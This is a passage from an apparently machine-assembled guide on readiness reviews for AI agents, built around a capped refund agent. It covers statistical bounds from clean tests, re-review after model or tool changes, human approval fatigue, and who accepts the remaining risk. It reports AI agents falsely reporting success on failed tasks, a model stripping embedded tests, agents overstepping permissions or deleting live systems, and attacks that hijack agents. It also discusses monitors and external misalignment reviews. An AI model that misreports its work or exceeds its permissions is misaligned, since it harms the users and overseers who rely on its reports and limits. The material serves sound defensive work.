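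Most entries on OWASP's list involve an attacker because it is a security list. Tool misuse and cascading failures can also happen by accident, but a team could defend itself well against every attack on the list and still have no working backup. Sotiropoulos's summary of the main mitigations includes measures for prevention and detection but none for restoring lost data. OWASP (2025) describes the list as a starting point. A team could use it to plan the attacks for the untrusted-text check and use the nine checks to decide whether to launch.

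### What clean tests can show

Most of the nine checks have a yes-or-no answer, but checking whether the agent does its job correctly means estimating how often it does. People tend to conclude too much from a test with no failures.

If an agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it succeeds in all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n trials succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, since an agent that failed 1% of the time would succeed in all 300 slightly less than 5% of the time.

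Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some surgeons were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend the rule for samples of more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate as high as 6%.

A support agent that handles 300 test requests without a mistake could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. If it issues 2,000 refunds a day, that would mean 20 wrong refunds a day. If the payment system blocks any refund above $50, those mistakes would cost at most $1,000 a day on average. The team would need 3,000 clean trials to be equally confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. Lowering the cap to $5 would also cut the estimated loss tenfold, but the agent could then handle far fewer cases.

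The 1% is an upper bound and shouldn't be used as the expected error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. For example, a company that compared the agent's 1% with its employees' measured error rate of 0.5% might reject an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its employees do.

The best estimate of the failure rate depends on what was assumed before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, 300 clean trials give an average estimate of 0.33%, or about seven wrong refunds a day. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about three a day. The paper recommends using whatever real information exists, such as the record of a similar agent. The upper bound is still the right number for deciding how large a loss to prepare for.

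The $1,000 estimate also depends on several assumptions about the test:

- **The trials are independent.** If the team ran 60 different requests five times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the request, it really has about 60 trials. The bound rises to 5%, or $5,000 a day.
- **The test requests resemble the real ones.** A test with no partial returns or foreign currencies says nothing about how the agent handles them.
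- **The graders catch every mistake.** If they notice only half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles to 2%.
- **The agent stays the same.** A new model, instruction or tool makes the old trials weaker evidence.

Attackers invalidate the 3/n rule because they break its second assumption, that each request is a random draw from the same population. An attacker searches for a request that works and then sends it repeatedly. An agent that fails on one honest request in a thousand might fail on every copy of the attacker's. If someone used such a request to get all 2,000 of a day's refunds at the $50 cap, the loss would be $100,000.

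Running more attack tests doesn't establish a limit on how often real attacks would succeed. Malandrino points teams to AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 629 security test cases. Passing all of them would be good news, but it wouldn't show that attacks succeed at most 3/629 of the time, or about 0.5%, because attackers don't pick at random from a public list.

A reviewer also cannot rely on a model's general safety score. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which could easily be chance. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks cover different kinds of risk, and four benchmarks is a small sample. But a model that ranks first on one benchmark may do badly on another, and none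 of them includes the company's own refund tool.

### Deciding on the refund agent

AWS's graduated-autonomy design is one way to use a test record to decide how much access an agent gets. Every new agent starts with read-only access, however well it did in testing. It gains write access and then more freedom if its score stays high enough over its last 50 actions, but it loses both immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum.

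Starting low and demoting quickly are both sensible, but 50 actions are too few for this agent. Even 50 perfect refunds leave an upper bound of 6% on the error rate, or up to 120 wrong refunds a day. An agent on probation also only reads, so its record is weak evidence of how it will handle payments. AWS presents its numbers as a starting template, and a company should set the length of the trial based on the loss it can accept.

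The refund agent should get capped writes, assuming it passes the other checks. It may pay up to 100 refunds a day of at most $50 each, and employees handle the rest. The payment system enforces both limits and refuses a second refund for the same order. With these limits, even an attack that succeeds every time costs no more than $5,000 a day, and employees who check each day's refunds should notice it quickly. If they find no mistakes in the first 3,000 refunds, which will take a month, the upper bound on the error rate for ordinary requests falls to 0.1%. The company can then raise the daily limit in steps, as long as it could bear the largest loss an attack could cause.

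If the payment system can't enforce the caps yet, the agent should get read-only access and draft refunds for employees to pay. The reviewer should refuse even this arrangement if the agent could look up any customer and send email to any address, because a hijacked agent could leak the whole customer list without write access.

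## How checklists and approvals go out of date

An approval like the refund agent's rests on tests of one model, one set of instructions and one payment tool, and on checklist questions written before any of them existed. Both go out of date. The agent can change after its review, and the checklist can still contain questions about systems that are no longer in use. The checklist can also grow so long that people stop reading it.

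### Keeping a list short and current

Checklists grow because every incident suggests a new question and nobody gets into trouble for adding one. At one point Google tried to curb the growth of its launch checklist by requiring a vice president's approval for each new question. Its launch engineers now follow two rules. They must show that a question matters, ideally by pointing to a previous launch disaster, and every instruction must be concrete, practical and reasonable for developers to carry out. Most companies have had too few agent disasters to apply the first rule strictly, but they can cite disasters at other companies, such as the PocketOS deletion.

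Rules for adding checklist items don't remove old ones, so Google's launch engineers make small corrections whenever they notice an outdated item. Once or twice a year, one of them also reviews the whole list for obsolete questions and updates the affected sections with the service owners.

Shared tools allowed much larger cuts to the checklist. Long sections on limiting the rate of requests became a single line, "Implement rate limiting using system X." But somebody has to revisit that line when the company replaces system X.

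Old checklist questions can also be misleading for a new type of product. Before Android, Google could usually fix a Gmail bug within hours or days by sending new code to browsers, but it couldn't update software on people's phones that way. Its launch engineers asked mobile experts which parts of the existing checklists still applied, and tried to keep each question's purpose in mind. For example, a question about rolling back a release is meant to ensure that a team can undo a bad launch. For an agent, that includes undoing the effects of emails it has already sent.

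AWS limits the length of its checklists by splitting them up. Besides its lists for different kinds of launch, it has lists for particular types of system, such as user consoles, so teams have fewer chances to get into the habit of typing "not applicable". The yearly review has its own checklist, which covers practices AWS has adopted since the launch and any changes to the system that nobody reviewed.

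According to AWS's *Iteration*, engineers called Ops Champions challenge a team's answers during its review. They also maintain the questions, so they can fix a question when they see it confuse a team.

AWS's *Ensure a consistent review of operational readiness* recommends thirty items or fewer for a first checklist. AWS's guide for agents has 150 practices, so a team that copied them all into a launch checklist would start with five times the recommended maximum.

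### Which changes need a new review

Approval for an agent goes out of date faster than approval for an ordinary service, because the agent's behavior can change when the supplier changes the model, when other companies change their tool descriptions, or as material builds up in the agent's memory and data. In the table below, an automatic test is one in which software reruns saved cases. In a partial review, a person also repeats the checks that the change affects. A full review repeats all nine checks and leads to a new launch decision.

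| What changed | Earlier evidence it weakens | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every test of what the agent chose to do | Full review, or a partial one if enforced limits cap the loss |
| Instructions | Tests of any behavior the wording affects | Automatic test, with a partial review if the wording concerns limits or approvals |
| Tool descriptions | Tests of whether the agent uses the tool correctly, and the search for hidden instructions | Automatic test and a partial review of the new text |
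| Permissions | The estimate of the worst possible damage | Full review if they are broader, automatic test if they are narrower |
| Connected data | Tests for planted instructions and leaks | Automatic test for new documents in an approved source, partial review for a new source |
| Volume of use | The estimate of daily losses and the staffing of approvals | Partial review before use passes the approved level |

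AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three levels of review. Minor rewording and logging changes need only automated validation. New tool integrations, restructured prompts and different model settings also need peer review. A new model, more autonomy, a new category of tool or a change to the guardrails needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner as well.

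AWS's middle group seems too lenient about added tools. A second payment tool wouldn't be a new category for the refund agent, but it could double the amount the agent can lose. AWS also assumes that minor rewording can't materially change behavior, which a team can only know after running the test.

A change in volume is easy to miss because the agent stays the same and no test fails. If the agent's error rate is at most 1%, it could average one wrong refund a day when it issues 100 a day, and 20 when it issues 2,000. If one refund in 50 needs a person's approval, the same increase takes the approvers from two decisions a day to 40.

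Evidence about enforced limits usually stays valid longer than evidence about an agent's behavior. A new model can't raise a cap in the payment system, and a backup that the agent's credentials couldn't delete last month is still safe if nobody has changed the credentials. A team that relies on enforced limits therefore has less to retest after each update, which is a practical reason to use them.

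### What happens after a model update

Recent measurements support treating a new model as a serious change, even when it is better overall. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined what models did with small tests embedded in Python code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A team that depended on those tests to catch bad code would have lost them by upgrading from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5.

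A model upgrade can improve average accuracy and still introduce many new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Qwen 3.0 got 22.6% of the judgments wrong that Qwen 2.5 had gotten right. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the figure was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Returning to an older model can also introduce mistakes. With one of the prompts, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. These figures are for single judgments, so they don't give a failure rate for agents, which make many judgments in a task and can sometimes correct themselves.

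A team also can't easily predict which cases will break when the model is updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence, on six benchmarks and found that none worked best on all of them. The safest course is to rerun the company's own cases.

Updates can also make an agent much safer. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they acted on targets without permission. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But OpenAI was still investigating what some of its test results meant for people's ability to monitor the model's reasoning. A company that relied on reading the agent's reasoning would need to recheck that safeguard, even though the agent was behaving better.

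Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from medium to the highest level increased its tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4. An hourly limit on tool actions that suited the agent at medium effort might stop it halfway through a job at the highest level.

A model's behavior can change without any announcement. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 while its programming interface stayed the same. One misrouted up to 16% of requests. In their own small test, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but their results varied between runs on the same prompt,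 so this could have been chance.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a sensible routine in which software tests a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes significantly. The software checks for broken rules and ignores harmless differences in wording. Chishti and colleagues would set a separate threshold for each type of risk, so that better writing can't make up for worse security. Because some changes are unannounced, the team should also run the tests on a schedule, perhaps every night.

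New instructions need the same tests. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared how agents performed with old and revised versions of skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular job. Agents that could run commands took the required action more often with the revised versions, by an average of 23 percentage points. An effect that large suggests that a careless edit could do real damage.

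### When a tool changes and the agent remembers the old one

Many agents keep notes or records of earlier tasks, which helps until a tool changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (*Experience Rot*, 2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one case, the name of the calendar's participant field changed from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had scheduled an earlier meeting kept writing "attendees", although the current tool definition listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

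When the documentation was complete, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents whose experience came from the old version succeeded in only 26% to 49%. They reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs. Telling them about the update barely helped. Checking the stored result after each write helped, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

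The six models did not include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may do better. Xu and colleagues also designed the changes to produce no errors. A tool that rejects unknown fields would have revealed the renamed field immediately, and a company can easily require this of its own tools.

Teams often retest a fresh copy of the agent. That copy would probably pass after the calendar changed, even though the copy in daily use failed most of the time. Teams therefore have to test the agent with its real memory or clear that memory when a tool changes.

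Changing the model can also make an approval out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 looked up past records 6.41 times per task, compared with 0.14 times for GPT-5.4, although both made similar numbers of calls to the systems they were working on. After such an upgrade, an agent might start relying on old notes that the previous model rarely opened.

### Pinned versions and expiry dates

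In *Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, AWS recommends keeping a register of approved tools. Each entry lists the approved version, the permissions the tool needs, the sensitivity of its data, the date of its security review and the approval's expiry date. Software blocks unregistered tools and removes those whose approval has lapsed. AWS warns against keeping the register only as a document, because agents can then bypass it.

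A service run by another company can change even when its version is pinned, so the nightly tests are still necessary. Withdrawing a tool may also be slow, because coding tools that use such a register typically refresh their copy every 24 hours. A company that needs to cut off a dangerous tool at once should block it at the gateway.

If an approval has an expiry date, the agent loses access to the tool unless somebody renews the approval. That is the safer default, but an overlooked date could halt refunds, so the team needs a warning several weeks ahead. Renewal should also require new test results, or people will soon renew approvals without checking anything.

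Yearly reviews are too infrequent for agents that change between them. In a March 2026 paper, AWS argued that AI systems should be reauthorized after significant changes, such as major model updates, rather than at fixed intervals. A company should do both, because a change triggers a review only if somebody notices it.

### Approvals that people stop reading

Reviewers sometimes approve an agent on the condition that a person agrees to each risky action. That safeguard weakens as the person gets used to agreeing.

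Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone proves little, since most requests are probably safe, but the results of Anthropic's experiment are more worrying. Partway through coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

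Anthropic published these figures to support its own automatic reviewer. The testers had none of their own data at stake, so people may be more careful at work. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher to justify counting human approval as a strong safeguard.

People who are careful elsewhere aren't necessarily careful with permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely.

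Knowing about past incidents didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported. Even so, a company probably shouldn't count a training session about PocketOS as a control.

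In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of 107 practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Yet Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. An impatient user can thus create a standing permission that no reviewer approved, so companies should check for these settings regularly and give them expiry dates.

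*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which asking for approval less often didn't make people better at rejecting overreach. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

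Those two rates aren't strictly comparable, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions. But the group with rules also blocked fewer of the seven overall, about 40% compared with 60%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Letting it announce publicly that the user was traveling is harder to defend, but 15 of the 31 people who saw that request approved it. A company should firmly block actions that an agent should never take, instead of depending on anyone's attention.

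### Automatic checks can go wrong too

Anthropic's reviewer, a model that checks commands before they run, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its success rate stayed level no matter how long the session lasted. This is strong evidence that automation can prevent the decline in attention seen in people.

An automated reviewer can be consistently wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure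 themselves. Given how its testers performed, human review can only work if such requests are rare and easy to understand.

Saved tests have a similar weakness. A test that only checked for the calendar's "accepted" response would have passed every failed meeting in Xu and colleagues' example. Chishti and colleagues wrote their test prompts around failures they expected, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure how much of a model's behavior such a set covers. If the team adds every new failure to the set, it will eventually face the same pruning problem Google had with its checklist.

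Automation can also hide an outdated rule. Once software takes over a checklist question, people no longer see it, so nothing prompts them to ask whether it still makes sense. If the company replaces its payment system, a check might keep confirming that the old system's refund cap is in place while the agent pays through the new one. So the yearly review should cover the automatic checks as well as the written questions.

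The team can also test its checks by deliberately breaking things in a copy of the system. It could give the agent a credential that is too broad, rename a field in the refund tool or remove the spending cap. If the checks still pass, the team should stop relying on them until somebody has fixed them.

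## Who answers for the risk that remains

A refund agent can pass every check and still lose money. If it is limited to 100 refunds a day of up to $50 each, an attacker could still take $5,000 a day. If employees look at the refunds only on weekday mornings, an attack that began on Friday afternoon could use up the limits for Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and then Monday's just after midnight. The company would have lost $20,000 by the time employees looked on Monday morning.

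The reviewers may have known this and reasonably let the launch go ahead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, makes the general point in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018): some risk remains however an organization responds to it. A passed review means that somebody looked and found nothing bad enough to stop the launch. It doesn't settle who does each of these four jobs:

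- finding the risk, by testing the agent or working out what its permissions allow
- accepting it, by deciding that the company will run the agent anyway
- responding when something goes wrong, including at 3 a.m. on a Sunday
- paying for it, in money, lost data or time

In a small team, one person might find a risk, accept it and respond to it, but the people harmed are often outside the company. If the agent wrongly refuses a $50 refund, the customer loses that money, and a spending cap doesn't prevent it. Car rental companies lost their bookings at PocketOS because of a risk that, as far as anyone has reported, nobody had found or accepted.

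### Reviewers who take over the service, and reviewers who don't

At Google, an SRE team reviews a service before agreeing to run it. The team will have to deal with any problems it misses, so it has a strong reason to look hard and insist on repairs. According to Google, SREs who join a project during design also take part in any decision to settle for a less-than-ideal design. They know what they are agreeing to, which should mean fewer arguments later. The developers stay on to help after the handover, so they can't simply unload a bad service on the SREs.

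The arrangement protects only the services that an SRE team takes on, and developers keep running the rest. Google considers that a good outcome when a service needs little attention, but some services stay with their developers because Google has too few SREs. A company that copied this arrangement for agents might find that no operations team wanted its riskiest agents. An operations team also handles only the failures that reach it. A wrong refund sets off no alarm, so customer service and finance would have to sort it out, and they may have had no part in the review.

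Google's launch engineers, by contrast, had to warn everyone with a stake in a launch when a team cut corners. Google used an architecture review to identify the owners of shared infrastructure as additional stakeholders, and its sample questions include whether any partners depend on the service and need notice of the launch. If the same practice applied to an agent, the team that runs the customer database would hear about the shortcut before the agent started writing to the database.

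This rewards candor, because the launch engineer has little to gain by hiding someone else's shortcut. But a stakeholder who hears about a risk hasn't necessarily agreed to it. Suppose the database team gets an email warning that the agent might corrupt some records, and nobody replies. If the agent then corrupts them, the launching team can claim that everyone knew. It would be better to ask the database team to accept or reject the risk.

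Most companies can't afford dedicated site reliability engineering (SRE) teams. Grafana Labs (2021), which makes monitoring software, describes a review for a company where product teams often do that work themselves. An experienced engineer, ideally from outside the product team, meets one of its members for 30 minutes every week or two to go through a checklist, and sometimes plays an attacker trying to break the system. This often took ten or more meetings over two or three months. The product team gets the issues they find as bugs, and the product passes once those are fixed.

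The reviewer doesn't take over the product, so a missed problem affects the reviewer less than it would at Google, and demanding unnecessary work has almost no consequences for the reviewer. But Grafana Labs has an on-call rotation that covers several products and draws engineers from different product teams, so a reviewer might sometimes have to deal with a problem they missed. A company could arrange this deliberately by putting the reviewer on call for the agent's first month.

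AWS leaves the residual risk and the follow-up work with the team that owns the service. This rewards speed and uses the team's knowledge well. It works less well when the harm falls on someone else, because the same engineers have to choose between building new features and making repairs that would mostly benefit customers. AWS also leaves medium and low risks out of the review to keep it light. That makes sense for each risk separately, but nobody has to consider them together, and several medium risks can combine into a serious one, as they did at PocketOS.

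### A named official accepts the risk

US federal agencies separate finding a risk from accepting it. Under NIST's framework, an assessor looks for weaknesses, rates how serious they are and can recommend repairs. An authorizing official then decides whether the agency will run the system. The official is a senior executive who typically controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. A representative can do the preparation, but only the official can accept the risk and sign the decision.

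The written decision includes any conditions on how the agency may use the system, an end date or a schedule for reviewing the decision, and any events that should prompt an earlier review. The official can withdraw the authorization if the system's owner breaks the conditions, and NIST gives the example of failing to maintain effective monitoring. If the official refuses to authorize a system that is already running, all activity on it stops. The weaknesses the official accepted stay in the assessment reports. If someone later fixes one, the assessors add the new result without changing the original.

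An official who signs alone has a strong reason to read the evidence, because they can't claim afterward that a committee decided. It also helps if the official controls the budget, because they can then pay for a repair instead of accepting the weakness.

The official who authorizes a system often has a reason to want it, and also decides how independent the assessor has to be. NIST expects the official to consider harm to individuals, other organizations and the nation, but those affected have no say in the decision. An official with a hundred systems to authorize may start approving whatever arrives, much as the Claude Code testers approved dangerous commands.

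NIST's voluntary AI framework, which the agency is now revising, focuses more on the people who might be harmed. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organizations to document the remaining risks to both the buyers of an AI system and its end users. It also asks that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and that someone be assigned to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended.

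The framework encourages openness toward buyers, who can compare the documented risks with their own plans. Its provisions for accepting risk are weaker, because "executive leadership" could mean a dozen people, and it doesn't call for a signature or an expiry date on each decision. Documentation also does little for a customer who is chatting with a refund agent and will never see a list of its risks. The framework also calls for a way for users to report problems and appeal the system's decisions, which would help that customer more. For the refund agent, that means an employee who will reconsider a refusal.

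### An agent with a borrowed login

All these arrangements depend on people being able to tell whose system it is, which is harder when an agent uses someone else's account. Suppose a company hasn't given its refund agent its own account, so the agent uses a support manager's login. Over a weekend, it pays 40 refunds to the wrong people. The log lists the manager as approving all 40, even though the manager was asleep when most of them were paid.

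| Party | What it controlled | How it might defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model tends to behave, and when it changes | It sold a general-purpose model and never approved it for payments |
| Tool supplier | What the payment tool allows, and whether it asks for confirmation | A valid account requested every refund |
| Deploying company | The choice of model, tool and login | The manager should not have let an agent use a personal login |
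| Manager | Whether to lend the login, and what to ask the agent to do | The company wanted the agent running and gave it no account |

All four defenses could be true, so it is more useful to ask what each party could have changed. Only the tool supplier could make its tool hold a payment for an hour, and only the model developer could retrain the model. But only the deploying company could decide whether to combine this model, tool and login, so somebody there should have accepted the risk of the combination.

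NIST takes a similar position on federal agencies that use an outside provider's system. The provider has its own authorization, but the customer agency issues a separate one and remains accountable for the risks to itself and to others. If the provider's evidence or safeguards fall short, the agency can ask for more, and if the provider refuses, the agency can add its own safeguards. The agency must also ensure that the provider reports significant changes. A company may struggle to get such reports from a model supplier, because suppliers publish little about changes to the models they host.

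The manager is the wrong person to accept the risk. Whoever approved the login the agent uses had in mind a person who might handle 20 refunds a day and would notice if one looked odd. Nobody decided that software could use the same permissions all weekend. Giving the agent its own account creates a point at which to make that decision, because somebody has to request access and somebody has to grant it.

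Amazon attributes the interruption in the Kiro incident to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The user error and the misconfiguration could be two different people's mistakes. The user is the engineer who ran the tool, but somebody else may have set up the role months earlier. Amazon's statement doesn't identify who configured it.

The senior employee who called the outages foreseeable may have meant that people at AWS had already seen the risk. Somebody restored the service, and customers in one region temporarily went without their cost reports. No public account identifies anyone who decided beforehand that an agent could use a role powerful enough to delete a live environment. Blaming the user afterward makes whoever happened to be nearest answer for a risk that nobody is publicly known to have accepted.

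Amazon's argument that the role was dangerous whoever held it is fair, but it strengthens the case that Amazon was responsible, because Amazon decides how people get such roles. Its remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, supports this reading better than its explanation does, because it changes the procedure for everyone. If one careless user had been the whole problem, retraining that user would have been enough.

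A contract can change who pays for a failure. According to the National Law Review's summary, NIST's guidance on secure AI development advocates clear agreements on security responsibilities among model producers, system builders and buyers. Before launch, someone at the company should read the current terms of both the model supplier and the tool supplier to find out how much each would pay after a failure, whether it must announce changes, and who is liable for what an agent does with a valid login. If the terms don't specify who is liable for the agent's actions, the company should budget as though it will pay.

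In the European Union, the AI Act also places some duties directly on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. The duties depend on what the system does, and the Act takes effect in stages, so the company needs legal advice on which ones apply on its launch date. It shouldn't assume that its contract with a supplier will cover them.

### Outside reviewers at AI laboratories

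The companies that develop the most advanced models have started bringing in outsiders to look for risks. Anthropic publishes its own assessment, most recently in its *Risk Report* (2026), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of several such reports.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic covered the same subject in its August report, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk from the company's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

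The terms of these reviews have improved quickly. In October, three METR researchers reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The researchers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing its comments. For the November review, METR also saw extensive additional non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed information.

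Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced a closer arrangement in which a METR team gets access much like an employee's. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

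Since launching GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before their release. The outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability, such as offensive cybersecurity.

Closer access should make METR better at finding risks, but it doesn't make METR responsible for accepting them. Anthropic writes that it wants to be publicly accountable for "the decisions we're making", which leaves the decisions with Anthropic. When METR published its view about the early warning threshold, Anthropic still had to decide how to respond. If METR turns out to be wrong, its reputation will suffer, but it won't have to contain the model or compensate anyone. OpenAI has similarly described independent evaluations as a supplement to the ones it runs under its own Preparedness Framework.

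The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't restrain the company because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic announced the new terms a month after Gyges wrote, and the rule against vetoes partly answers the criticism. The objection about authority still holds. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices.

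METR's lack of authority matters most if people treat its reviews as permission. The reviews can still inform people who do have authority, such as directors, regulators and large customers. Without METR's review in May, outsiders would have had much less reason to doubt Anthropic's argument about automated research. There is also a good reason not to ask METR to accept the risk. A reviewer who had signed off on a model would have to admit a mistake to report a problem with it later.

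A laboratory could require a named executive to answer every serious finding in writing by a deadline, and to choose whether to fix the problem, accept the risk or stop the work. A company that hires outside testers for its refund agent could do the same. Otherwise it may file their report without acting on it and still tell customers that the agent has had an independent review.

Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well find a gap in the argument, but a person still has to decide whether the gap matters, because the model has no budget and no job to lose.

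### A sample risk acceptance

The refund agent's acceptance could fit on one page. The name and numbers here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ana Reyes, director of customer service. Only she can sign or renew this acceptance. |
| Permission | The agent may pay up to 100 refunds a day, of at most $50 each, from its own account. |
| Remaining risk | An attacker could make it pay false refunds up to both caps. Testing has not ruled out an error rate as high as 1% on ordinary requests. |
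| Limit | $5,000 a day, and $20,000 between checks. Losses come out of the customer service budget. |
| Response | The engineer on call stops the agent. The customer service manager on duty corrects the refunds and reconsiders any refusal that a customer disputes. |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027. The agent loses write access that day unless the owner signs again. |
| Withdrawal | The acceptance ends if the agent pays any refund above a cap, if employees find more than ten wrong refunds in 30 days, or if they miss a weekday check. |
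| Restart | The engineer on call can stop the agent without asking anyone. Only the owner can restart it, after signing a new acceptance. |

Reyes runs the department that benefits from the agent, which gives her a reason to be lenient about its risks. Charging the losses to her budget counteracts this. She still doesn't bear the cost when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, so the page gives the customer a way to reach a person.

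The threshold of ten wrong refunds allows for some bad luck. At 100 a day, the agent pays 3,000 refunds in 30 days. If it gets 0.1% of them wrong, it will average three mistakes in that time and will exceed ten by chance less than once in 3,000 such periods. If it gets 1% wrong, it will average 30 and will almost certainly exceed the threshold. The threshold only works if employees notice the mistakes, which is why a missed check also ends the acceptance.

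NIST lets an agency drop the expiry date once its monitoring is good enough to support ongoing decisions. A company with a new agent should keep the date, because its monitoring is also new and a supplier could change the model without notice.

Writing down the limit also makes it easier to find errors in it. December 25, 2026, is a Friday. If nobody checks refunds that day, an attack that starts on Thursday afternoon could use up the daily cap five times before Monday's check and cost $25,000, more than Reyes has accepted. She would have to arrange a check on Christmas Day, lower the daily cap for the week or sign for the larger amount.

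## Whether readiness reviews prevent incidents

When Reyes signs for the refund agent, she assumes that the review made a serious loss less likely. Nobody has yet shown this by comparing reviewed and unreviewed agents. The usual case for readiness reviews combines three claims:

- Reviews find real defects before launch.
- Fixing those defects prevents incidents that would otherwise have happened.
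- The prevented incidents would have cost more than the reviews.

There is good evidence that reviews find defects, but much less that finding them prevents incidents. A team may ignore a defect, the defect may be harmless, or ordinary testing might have caught it anyway. Hardly anyone has measured whether the reviews are worth their cost.

### What reviewers found at Wolters Kluwer

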